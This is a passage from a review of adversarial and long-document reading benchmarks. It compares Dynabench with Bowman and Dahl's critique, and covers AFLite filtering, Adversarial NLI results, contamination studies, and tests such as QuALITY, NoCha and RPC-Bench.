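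The two studies also kept different questions. Wallace and colleagues trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the fairest comparison in the other trial is the random sample of adversarial questions, which trailed ordinary questions by only 1.3 points. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the set that contained only successful attempts.

A real difference remains on new ordinary questions about the trial's own Wikipedia passages, where RoBERTa scored 72.5% after training on the random draw and 74.4% after training on ordinary questions. Wallace and colleagues found the same order in their early rounds, but it reversed in later ones. The reading trial had three questions per passage instead of hundreds, so it may have stopped too early for adversarial writing to help. Or more rounds may help with inference but not with finding answers in a passage. Wallace and colleagues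 called for repeating their experiment with question answering.

### Tests with large language models

Recent experiments mostly replace the human writers with software. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to these trials. It aimed to train a small language model, LLaMA3-8B, to understand three commercial contracts. A stronger model wrote questions about each contract, compared its own answers with the small model's, and revised the questions to increase the disagreement. The researchers then trained the small model on the final questions and the stronger model's answers.

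On 491 test questions about the contracts, the small model averaged 69.5% without this training and 82.7% with it. It averaged 75.8% after training on difficult questions that the stronger model had written without seeing the small model's answers. The adversarial questions' lead of nearly seven points is too large to be sampling error alone, but it may not all come from targeting the small model's weaknesses, since only those questions were repeatedly revised. As in the experiment with ten paragraphs, the test covered the same documents as the training. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (Kim, 2026), a small pilot on legal argument, found no benefit from a live adversary over otherwise identical training.

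Other researchers have studied difficulty without an adversary. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels by how well thousands of language models had answered them, then fine-tuned models on one level at a time. Training helped mainly on questions of similar difficulty, and models trained on the hardest questions sometimes got worse at easy ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in image classifiers. Training on hard photographs raised accuracy on similar photographs by 7% but lowered it by 14% on a set of unusual images.

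The best difficulty for training data may depend on how much of it there is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on mathematics problems and measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution. Removing the hardest tenth of the problems helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. They explain that a model can't learn hard material from a few examples, but soon learns all it can from easy material. Similarly, in the inference experiment, ordinary sentences gave better results in the early rounds and adversarial ones did so later, though mathematics is a very different task from reading.

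Hard questions look better with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and learns from which attempts succeed. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) got their largest gains from the 10% of questions that a model failed most often. The method needs a mixture of right and wrong attempts at each question. Easy questions soon stop providing that mixture, and questions that the model never answers correctly don't provide it at all.

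Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, tested how hard the questions should be. They had one model both write questions from documents and answer them without seeing the documents. If *p* is the share of correct attempts, the variance of the results is *v* = *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. The question writer's reward was

*r* = exp(−(*v* − 0.25)² / 0.02).

A question that the model answers correctly in four of eight attempts gets a reward of 1, and one that it answers correctly only once gets 0.37. An alternative rule, 1 − *p*, rewards failure, so the harder question would get 0.875 and the easier one 0.5. After training with the first formula, the model averaged 44.9% on mathematics and general reasoning tests, compared with 40.7% with the alternative and 35.8% before training.

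*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward for questions about long documents, which the model could consult while answering. The question writer received no reward for questions the model always or never answered correctly, and a penalty for those it could answer without the documents. By contrast, the crowdworkers who wrote against BERT earned the same bonus whether their question was slightly too hard for the model or impossible for anyone to answer. *SPELL*'s method produced larger gains on six benchmarks than training on a fixed set of questions written by another model.

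## Whether a test built from one model's errors is fair

Two groups disagreed about whether questions that fool a model should replace saturated tests. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed tests that people renew in rounds by writing questions that fool the best current models. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued for keeping and improving ordinary test sets, whose questions come from the same source as the training data.

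### Two ways to replace a saturated test

Dynabench is a website that Facebook's researchers opened in September 2020. Each task starts with one or more strong models. People write examples to fool them, and other people check the ones that succeed. The checked examples serve as a test and as training data for a stronger model, which people then try to fool in the next round. Kiela and colleagues wanted a test that would last longer than GLUE, a collection of nine language tests that had saturated within a year. They also thought that a system's worst cases matter more than its average performance once people rely on it for something critical. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), emphasised another measure, how easily people can fool a model.

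Bowman and Dahl agreed that the old tests were worn out but disagreed about the remedy. They set four criteria for a benchmark:

1. A high score should mean that a system does the task reliably on that kind of text. A clear lead should then reappear on any other reasonable test of the same task.
2. The answer key should be correct, and the test should either leave out ambiguous questions or allow for several answers.
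3. The test should have enough questions, or hard enough ones, to detect any difference between systems that matters.
4. The test should expose harmful social biases and should not reward systems for having them.

They believed no benchmark for a broad, difficult language task met all four, and they knew of no simple way to check the first. For the fourth, they suggested running bias tests alongside the main one. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, already required a test of gender bias, but most papers left out the result.

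### Equally good models with unequal scores

Bowman and Dahl's main objection to adversarial tests is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose models A and B each miss 200 of 1,000 questions, and 80 of those questions defeat both. A researcher builds a new test from A's 200 errors. A scores 0% by construction. B misses the 80 shared questions, gets the other 120 right and scores 60%, although both models scored 80% on the original questions. If *E*(A) and *E*(B) are the sets of questions that each model misses, B's score on the new test is

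1 − |*E*(A) ∩ *E*(B)| / |*E*(A)| = 1 − 80/200 = 0.6.

B's other 120 errors do not count because those questions are not on the test.

The new test can also misrank models that had no part in building it. Suppose a better model, C, misses only 150 of the original questions but shares 120 of those errors with A, perhaps because the two learned from similar text. C scores 40% on the new test, 20 points below B. Developers can thus raise a model's rank by changing which questions it misses, without reducing how many it misses. Bowman and Dahl suggest that someone could do this on purpose by avoiding the text used to pre-train the model whose errors make up the test.

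Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong also narrows a test. If that model has mastered a skill, questions about it drop out, as many "when" questions did in Kaushik and colleagues' trial. A later model can then lack the skill without losing points.

None of this applies to counting how often people fool each model. If equally skilled writers tried to fool A and B separately, they should succeed about equally often. Bowman and Dahl favour holding such competitions occasionally, alongside a conventional test. They object to reusing the questions that fooled one model as a test for the others.

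### How AFLite filters a dataset

It would be very expensive to have people write the same test against twenty different models. The most extensive evidence on fairness therefore comes from adversarial filtering, which needs no new questions. A program called AFLite does the filtering. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a dataset of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it in detail:

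1. Fine-tune a model, the adversary, on a small part of the dataset and then discard that part. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items for this.
2. Run the adversary once on each remaining question and save its internal representation of the question, which is a list of numbers. These numbers never change afterwards.
3. Split the questions at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on one part to predict the answers from the saved numbers, and have it answer the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
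4. Give each question *i* a predictability score, *p*(*i*) = correct predictions for *i* / all predictions for *i*. Only classifiers that did not train on *i* make predictions for it.
5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number and only if they reach a threshold such as 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the questions that are left. Stop when too few reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

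With 64 splits, a question might fall outside the training part 50 times. If the classifiers answer it correctly in 45 of those 50 cases, its score is 0.9 and AFLite removes it.

AFLite is based on the idea that if a very simple classifier trained on other questions can predict a question's answer, the question probably contains a regular pattern that gives the answer away. Le Bras and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, points arranged in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't separate. They added giveaway features to 75% of the points, and the linear classifier then did well. AFLite removed many of those points. On the remaining data, the linear classifier struggled again, while a more flexible one could still do the task.

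It is harder to tell what AFLite removes from real text. The saved numbers come from a pre-trained model that has learned a great deal about language, so the adversary may predict an answer from the question's meaning. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may discard questions that are simply easy.

The table shows accuracy on SNLI, the inference dataset, after filtering with three different adversaries. ESIM is an older network without a pre-trained language model, and the first column of scores is for a version with ELMo added.

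| Adversary | ESIM with ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| ESIM | 61.5 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 54.2 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 51.9 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 77.8 |

Filtering also shrank the training set, but that explains little of the drop. When Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random subset of the same size, it still scored 88.3%.

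The three models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points when BERT was the adversary and by 5.6 when RoBERTa was. We would expect this if filtering hurts the adversary most, though three models are too few to establish it.

AFLite removed some real shortcuts. HANS tests whether models rely on overlapping words and similar cues. When RoBERTa was trained on a filtered third of SNLI instead of all of it, its score rose from 88.4% to 94.1% on one part of HANS and from 28.2% to 46.3% on another.

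### Eighteen adversaries

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested fairness directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 pre-trained models, from a very small BERT to the largest versions of DeBERTa, and trained them on the full training sets. They then filtered only the test questions, using each model in turn as the adversary, and evaluated all 18 models on every filtered test. They did this for two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

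Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all but the weakest models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on SNLI fell to a similar range. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA became harder too, but most models stayed well above chance.

When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with a model, the filtering hurt that model more than the others. It usually dropped several places in the ranking of 18, and it never rose. Only the weakest models kept their places, because they had no room to fall. However, measuring the drop in places can exaggerate small differences in score. On the full MNLI test, only 1.7 points separated the seven best models.

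The rankings of the other models also changed. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries scrambled the order. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the adversary. Phang and colleagues give two possible explanations. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that most answers are close to guesses and a few lucky ones decide a model's rank. The second explanation fits MNLI and SNLI, where all scores were between 35% and 45%, but it does little to defend the tests, since one that ranks models by luck is no better than a saturated one.

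Filtering also selected items that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and an item needed three matching labels to get into the dataset. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test but 73.2% on the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary. The human scores in the SNLI table come from the same kind of labels, so their ten-point fall means people disagreed more about the remaining items. Some of those items may be hard, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Using several adversaries at once might make filtering fairer to each of them, but Phang and colleagues found that agreement dropped with every adversary.

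### Adversarial NLI, round by round

For *Adversarial NLI*, people wrote the test in three rounds. Each writer got a passage and a target label and wrote a sentence to fit them. If the model chose the right label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the others. A sentence that fooled the model could enter the test only if at least two other people confirmed it. For a passage about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name, one writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

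| Round | Opponent | Passages | Attempts that fooled it, confirmed | Average time per confirmed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa, retrained | Wikipedia, news, fiction and others | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

These rates allow a fairly direct comparison of the models, because writers tried to fool each one separately. They fooled RoBERTa less than half as often as they fooled BERT.

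The test sets are less fair to the models whose errors were used to build them. The next table gives the accuracy of three models after training on SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset and all three rounds.

| Model | SNLI | MNLI | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 91.8 | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
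| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 16.4 points on the questions written against BERT, but by less than one point on those written against RoBERTa. The later rounds were harder for every model, which would itself shrink the gaps. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why XLNet trailed RoBERTa in the first three columns and led in the last two. XLNet's leads of 1.8 points on the 1,000 questions in round 2 and 3.9 points on the 1,200 in round 3 could be partly luck, but they agree with the filtering results. Using several copies of RoBERTa evidently did not solve the problem, probably because the copies had similar weaknesses.

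No model in the table averaged more than 55.1% over the three rounds. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported scores for eight large language models on the unaltered text, ranging from 51.4% for OLMo 3 7B to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The eight did not include a current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the best current model probably scores higher.

These newer scores are a point in favour of adversarial tests. The small OLMo model beat GPT-4o by 7.3 points on MNLI but trailed it by 20 on *Adversarial NLI*. The second result is much easier to believe, given how often MNLI's wording gives away the answer. A bias against RoBERTa matters less when RoBERTa is not one of the models being ranked, and by 2026 the adversarial test was the more informative of the two.

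### How many questions a test needs

Bowman and Dahl's third criterion is an argument for hard tests. Raising accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, as does raising it from 98.0% to 98.1%. But the second gain is a tenth as large in percentage points, so it is harder to distinguish from chance. By their account, detecting the first gain takes a few thousand questions, and detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many.

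Their factor of a hundred is probably too high. Let *d* be the difference in accuracy between two models and *s* the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *s* / *d*²

questions. If *s* is 4%, detecting a rise from 80% to 81% takes 7.85 × 0.04 / 0.01² = 3,140 questions. With the same *s*, a rise from 98.0% to 98.1% would take 314,000. But two models that miss 2.0% and 1.9% of the questions can't differ on more than 3.9% of them, and would normally differ on far fewer. If *s* shrinks in proportion to the errors, to 0.4%, the test needs 31,400 questions, or ten times as many as the first.

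Even 31,400 questions is more than three times the size of SQuAD 1.1's hidden test set. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. They think this is affordable occasionally, and that researchers should weigh the expense against the time and computing power wasted when they can't measure progress.

Comparing two models takes fewer questions when the questions are harder, but filtering an old test doesn't help. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better. Deleting questions that both get right lowers both scores and widens the gap between them, but adds no evidence. Writing new questions on which the models differ does add evidence, so in this respect it has a clear advantage over filtering.

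### Dynabench's replies and its later history

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. To avoid a bias against one opponent, they proposed using several with different designs, and a fourth round of inference questions used two. In the earlier example, A and B could take turns as the opponent, so that half of the test came from each model's errors. Both would then score 30%. But a third model that was equally good and shared 80 errors with each of them would score 60%, so newcomers would keep their advantage. Kiela and colleagues admit that they cannot account for future models, but they assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable substitute.

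They also recommended scoring models on every round and on good ordinary test sets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. This is a better answer because the ordinary tests still cover skills that the models used to build the adversarial rounds had already mastered. It also resembles Bowman and Dahl's idea of a conventional test with occasional adversarial competitions. On comparing results as the test changes, Kiela and colleagues point out that machine translation researchers already use new test sets in different years and accept that the scores aren't comparable.

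Human checking seems to have worked fairly well. An expert who read 500 examples from each round of *Adversarial NLI* flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Each example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Kiela and colleagues argued that the higher price could be worth paying if adversarial datasets lasted longer, and *Adversarial NLI* has outlasted MNLI.

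*Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) later let anyone set up a task on Dynabench with a short configuration file. Facebook then passed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks, which counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples when it took over. By 2023 the site also hosted contests in choosing and evaluating training data, as Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes.

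MLCommons has since merged Dynabench and those contests into one working group. The group's goals, listed on its page *Data-centric ML*, include three new Dynabench tasks a year and a sustainable source of funding. Its main research question is whether collecting data with people and models in the loop leads to faster progress. Kiela and colleagues had started from the hypothesis that it does.

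## Long documents and newly published texts

Researchers can also make a reading test harder by choosing longer or newer texts, without having anyone write questions meant to fool a model. A 100,000-word novel gives a model far more to keep track of than a Wikipedia paragraph. If a text was published after a model was trained, the model can't have learned its contents beforehand.

Disguising a well-known text doesn't achieve this. ∞Bench, which uses novels available online, changes character names and other key details, much as Hermann and colleagues replaced names with codes. When Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered novels, the model recognised the originals and identified the changes.

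### Exact and paraphrased contamination

Even if the text is unfamiliar, a model may have seen the test questions or something close to them. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of contamination. An exact duplicate is a training example that contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. For example, one programming test asks for a function that flattens a nested list (a list containing other lists), and the training data of the model OLMo 3 includes a different program that does the same.

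OLMo 3's developers publish its training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pre-training text. Software picked out the examples closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged which were duplicates. They found semantic duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. Developers' contamination filters mostly look for matching wording, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

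MuSR, which asks questions about short stories such as murder mysteries, is the closest thing to a reading test in the study. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in their search, so they generated some. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on duplicates of 125 questions and then tested it on 125 others. As a control, they used TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, other half | TrueDetective |
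|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates (three versions) | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |

Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because OLMo 3 improved on new questions from the same benchmark but not on TrueDetective, a related one. However, TrueDetective is a weak control. OLMo 3 scored barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard to reveal an improvement.

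A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were duplicates of a given MBPP question, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers therefore put four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 MuSR questions into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained without the duplicates. For OLMo 3, part of the gap arose because the copy trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

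That dose is realistic for programming exercises. Scores on a test based on stories would rise ten points only if its questions had as many variants in the training data as MBPP's do, and the search found none for MuSR. In the first experiment, scores rose as much on the half of the questions the model had not seen in duplicate as on the half it had. The model had evidently learned how to do MuSR questions in general, just as fine-tuned systems had always learned to do SQuAD questions from its training set. Unlike that openly known training, contamination gives some models practice that nobody knows about.

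In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of memorised answers alone. Each of 2,048 small tasks in Python or the database language SQL offers four values, and an arbitrary code determines which is correct. A model that hasn't seen the code's value can only guess. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, then compared them on every task. Accuracy was about 25% when a copy hadn't seen the answers and 28.1% to 35.7% when it had, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models and two languages. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, but changing their technical structure reduced it to between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

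The training data repeated each answer 64 times, and Singh set how strongly the extra training influenced the models, so the size of the gain doesn't apply to other benchmarks. But the experiment is good evidence that rewording a test doesn't undo the effects of exposure. It provides no direct evidence about reading, and for the related task of natural language inference, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had found that shortcuts rather than exposure explained why models handled deleted words.

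### Publishing a test without its text

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose releasing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A model learns in training by predicting each next word, so it needs the words themselves. To answer a question, it needs only the numbers it computed and stored while processing the text. Benchmark makers could therefore publish these numbers with the correct answers and keep the questions private.

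They set three requirements. Nobody should be able to reconstruct the text at a reasonable cost, the model should answer about as it would with the original text, and the numbers should be translatable for use in other models. Al-Lawati and colleagues point to research in which scientists connected parts of different networks with little loss of performance.

For a reading test, the first two requirements seem to conflict. If the stored numbers let a model answer detailed questions about a passage, they would probably also let it copy out the passage if told to. A translation between models would also have to keep exact names and dates, or the test would measure the translation's quality.

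### QuALITY and the hurried reader

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted *QuALITY* to have questions that nobody could answer by searching for a phrase. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read stories and articles of about 1,500 to 6,000 words and write ten multiple-choice questions on each. Other people read the whole text without a time limit and confirmed that each question had one correct answer. Five more people saw the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five seconds to choose. If most of these five got a question wrong, it counted as HARD and its writer earned a bonus. The final dataset has 6,737 questions, half of them HARD.

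The hurried readers filled the role that the opposing model plays in adversarial data collection. Pang and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl's concern that a test written against one model is less useful for comparing others (Bowman worked on both papers). They add that the models of the time did so badly on long texts that the writers would have learned little from their mistakes. The method cost $9.10 a question, about twelve times as much as AdversarialQA.

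| Reader | All | HARD |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Best model without the text | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| Best model with as much of the text as fitted | 39.5 | 35.3 |
| Best model with 300 words of excerpts | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| People (majority of three) | 93.5 | 89.1 |

Software chose the excerpts by comparing each sentence with the question. When it compared them with the correct answer instead, the best score on the development questions rose to 78.3%, still 15 points below the human score. Pang and colleagues conclude that the questions "require reasoning over the full passage".

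The evidence for this is weak. The model may have failed to understand an adequate excerpt, and choosing excerpts by the correct answer partly reveals the answer. When the untimed readers rated how much of the text each question needed, only 26% of their ratings for HARD questions, and 22% for the others, were for a third of the text or more. *L-Eval* (2023), which reuses 20 of the stories, likewise reports that extracting paragraphs is enough for most QuALITY questions. It adds questions that do need the whole document, but a program could answer one of them, "How many words are there in the story?", without understanding the text.

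Besides filtering out questions that a quick search could answer, the time limit probably favored HARD questions with a tempting wrong answer, because people who run out of time pick the most plausible option. That would explain why even the model without the text did worse on HARD questions.

The scores from 2021 are a poor guide to current models' performance, because the best systems then worked from short excerpts, while by 2024 several models could process a whole novel. QuALITY is also a weak test of how models handle unseen text, because current models have probably trained on many of its stories and articles. The stories date mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, the other articles mostly from the 1990s, and all are free to copy.

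### NoCha and its pairs of claims

For *NoCha*, Karpinska and colleagues recruited 23 people who had recently read new novels on their own, which avoided paying anyone to read a book. The whole dataset cost $3,330. The readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The pairs cover 67 books, which average about 98,500 words. Of these, 63 were published in 2023 or 2024 and four are classics.

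The NoCha website gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the key is actually the cure for a poison.

The model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and scores a point only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. If it judges each claim correctly with probability *p*, and the two judgements are independent, its chance of a point is *p*². Guessing gives *p* = 0.5, so a model that guesses gets 50% of the claims right but 25% of the pairs. A model that calls every claim true also gets half of the claims right, but none of the pairs.

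| Model | True claims | False claims | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 75.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2 | 64.7 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7 | 83.7 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 | 83.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 78.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7 | 78.1 | 34.2 |
| Command R (open weights) | 74.4 | 44.3 | 22.5 |

Each model attempted only pairs from books it could process, but the order of the first six barely changes on the 354 pairs they all attempted. Command R scored below 25% because it tended to answer "true", which made it get pairs wrong.

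The human score of 97.4% is for single claims. Six people who had read the same books as the writers checked 152 claims and agreed with 148 of the labels. If those claims formed 76 pairs, the readers got between 94.7% and 97.4% of the pairs right, depending on how the four disagreements were spread across pairs. GPT-4o scored 76.7% on single claims, so people led by about 21 points on claims and about 40 on pairs.

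GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly contradictions. It got both claims right in 344 of 617 pairs and both wrong in only 15. In the other 258 pairs (42% of the total), it gave both claims the same label, even though exactly one can be true. It might have resolved many of these contradictions if it had seen the two claims together.

*SciTrue* (2026), a later test on short scientific claims, shows how much that can matter. When judging one claim at a time, Claude Fable 5 got 74.4% of pairs right and GPT-5.5 got 69.9%. A combination of three models scored 72.2%, and 93.5% when it could use the fact that exactly one claim in each pair was true. A low pair score may therefore reflect difficulty setting the cutoff between true and false, even when the model can identify which claim is better supported.

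Correct labels didn't always come with correct explanations. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for books they knew. They found faults in the explanations for 22% of GPT-4o's correct labels and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. In one case, GPT-4o rightly rejected a claim about who helped a character dispose of a body, but part of its evidence was a quotation that doesn't appear in the novel.

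Unfamiliar content may also have made the test harder. The six leading models judged 56.4% of pairs correctly for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary ones and 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction, where readers have to learn how the world works from the book itself. Speculative novels were also the longest on average, but historical novels were longer than contemporary ones and still easier, so length can't fully explain the differences.

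The researchers keep NoCha private and add new books. They added 164 pairs from 13 books in November 2024, according to NoCha's *Genie Lamp A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, a copy of the website. Later scores are scarce. By June 2026, Wizwand's *SOTA Long narrative understanding QA benchmarks and papers with code*, an online list of results, listed a score of 65.1% for a system called MiA-RAG, but it doesn't show which books the score covers. The score also doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

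### Finding the evidence or understanding it

A long text could be difficult only because the relevant sentence is hard to find. Researchers usually test a model's ability to find information with a "needle in a haystack" task, in which they insert an unrelated sentence into a long document and ask about it. GPT-4 Turbo found the needle 100% of the time but got only 40.2% of NoCha's pairs right. Trouble finding the evidence could still explain the gap, because evidence in a novel is harder to spot than an unrelated sentence.

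Karpinska and colleagues therefore had readers of eight books classify 121 pairs by how much of the book a person needs to judge each pair. The table shows the average score of the six leading models when given the whole book, and GPT-4o's score when a search program gave it 50 excerpts, totaling about 17% of a book on average.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, excerpts |
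|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4 | 59.8 | 73.3 |
| A longer passage | 39.7 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 47.9 | 41.6 | 41.4 |

The models did worse when the evidence was spread out, but the first row rests on only 15 pairs, and those claims may have been simpler in other ways.

Four collections of short stories allowed a cleaner experiment. Each claim concerned a single story. The models judged it once with only that story, about 21,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and once with the whole collection, about 129,000. The claim and the evidence were the same both times, so any loss had to come from the extra text. Claude 3 Opus lost as much as 44.5 points. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had smaller but still substantial losses, and the Gemini models were fairly stable.

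So for some models, much of the difficulty came from irrelevant text. But every model also made mistakes with the single story, which suggests that understanding was a problem too. Epoch AI describes a benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, that reports the two separately. It asks the same question about several versions of a story, from the original down to one cut almost to the shortest text that keeps the key details.

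*NovelHopQA* (2025) holds length constant and varies the number of reasoning steps. Given 64,000 tokens from a novel, seven models had an average accuracy about 12 points lower on questions that needed four steps than on questions that needed one. *Oolong* (2025) tests how well models combine information from across a text. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9% at 8,000 tokens to 62.4% at 128,000, and GPT-5's fell from 85.6% to 46.4%. These drops reflect both greater length and harder reasoning, because a longer text also contains more information to combine.

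Training on long texts helps to some extent. *CLIPPER* (2025) describes training models on true and false claims that software wrote from outlines and summaries of books. The models improved at checking claims about stories, but NoCha's claims remained harder than the software's, probably because NoCha's human writers asked about details that an outline leaves out.

### RPC-Bench and questions from peer review

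The questions in *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) come from expert reviewers who had already read the papers closely. Their reviews of computer science papers are public on the website OpenReview, along with the authors' replies. Language models split these exchanges into separate questions and answers and rewrote them. Four annotators with at least a master's degree then corrected the questions used for validation and testing, and made sure the final version of the paper contained each answer. The test has 2,787 questions about 200 papers. A quarter ask whether a claim is true, and the rest call for a written answer about what the researchers did, how or why.

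Two language models mark each written answer for correctness, completeness and conciseness. Correctness and completeness combine in the same way as precision and recall in F1. GPT-5 got 69.1 and 67.3, so its score is

2 × 69.1 × 67.3 / (69.1 + 67.3) = 68.2.

GPT-5 had the highest score, 68.2, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 65.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 64.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with 61.5. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of questions answered correctly. The main results include no score for people, so it is hard to know what a good reader would get.

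Chen and colleagues also multiply the score by conciseness, which lowers GPT-5's score to 37.5. They see this as a sign of "substantial gaps" in understanding, but their own fine-tuning experiment suggests that it reflects the length of the answers. After training on RPC-Bench's questions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote shorter answers, and its combined score rose from 13.6 to 25.0 even though its score for correctness and completeness slipped from 32.7 to 32.4. GPT-5's answers averaged about 1,700 characters, twice as long as the reference answers but well within the 3,000 that the instructions allowed.

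The marking is also open to doubt. Chen and colleagues chose as judges the two models that agreed best with people. By their figures, these were Gemini 3 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 helped to mark its own answers. The judges' overall ranking of models correlated at about 0.92 with human preferences, but they were much less reliable in comparing individual answers.

The material in RPC-Bench is less new than its publication date suggests. The test papers date from 2024, and the researchers favoured papers with at least 50 citations, which people are most likely to have discussed online. The reviews and replies are also public. A model that trained on them has seen semantic duplicates of the test, and rewording the questions wouldn't remove that advantage.

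Chen and colleagues reply that if the scores came from memory, newer models would do steadily better, but GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5. However, Claude and Gemini both improved from one version to the next, and a newer model hasn't necessarily trained on more of these papers. A stronger check would compare scores on the 2024 papers with scores on papers that appeared after each model's training ended. The newest models they tested came out in December 2025, so their results don't show how models from late 2026 would do.

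## Comparisons across many benchmarks

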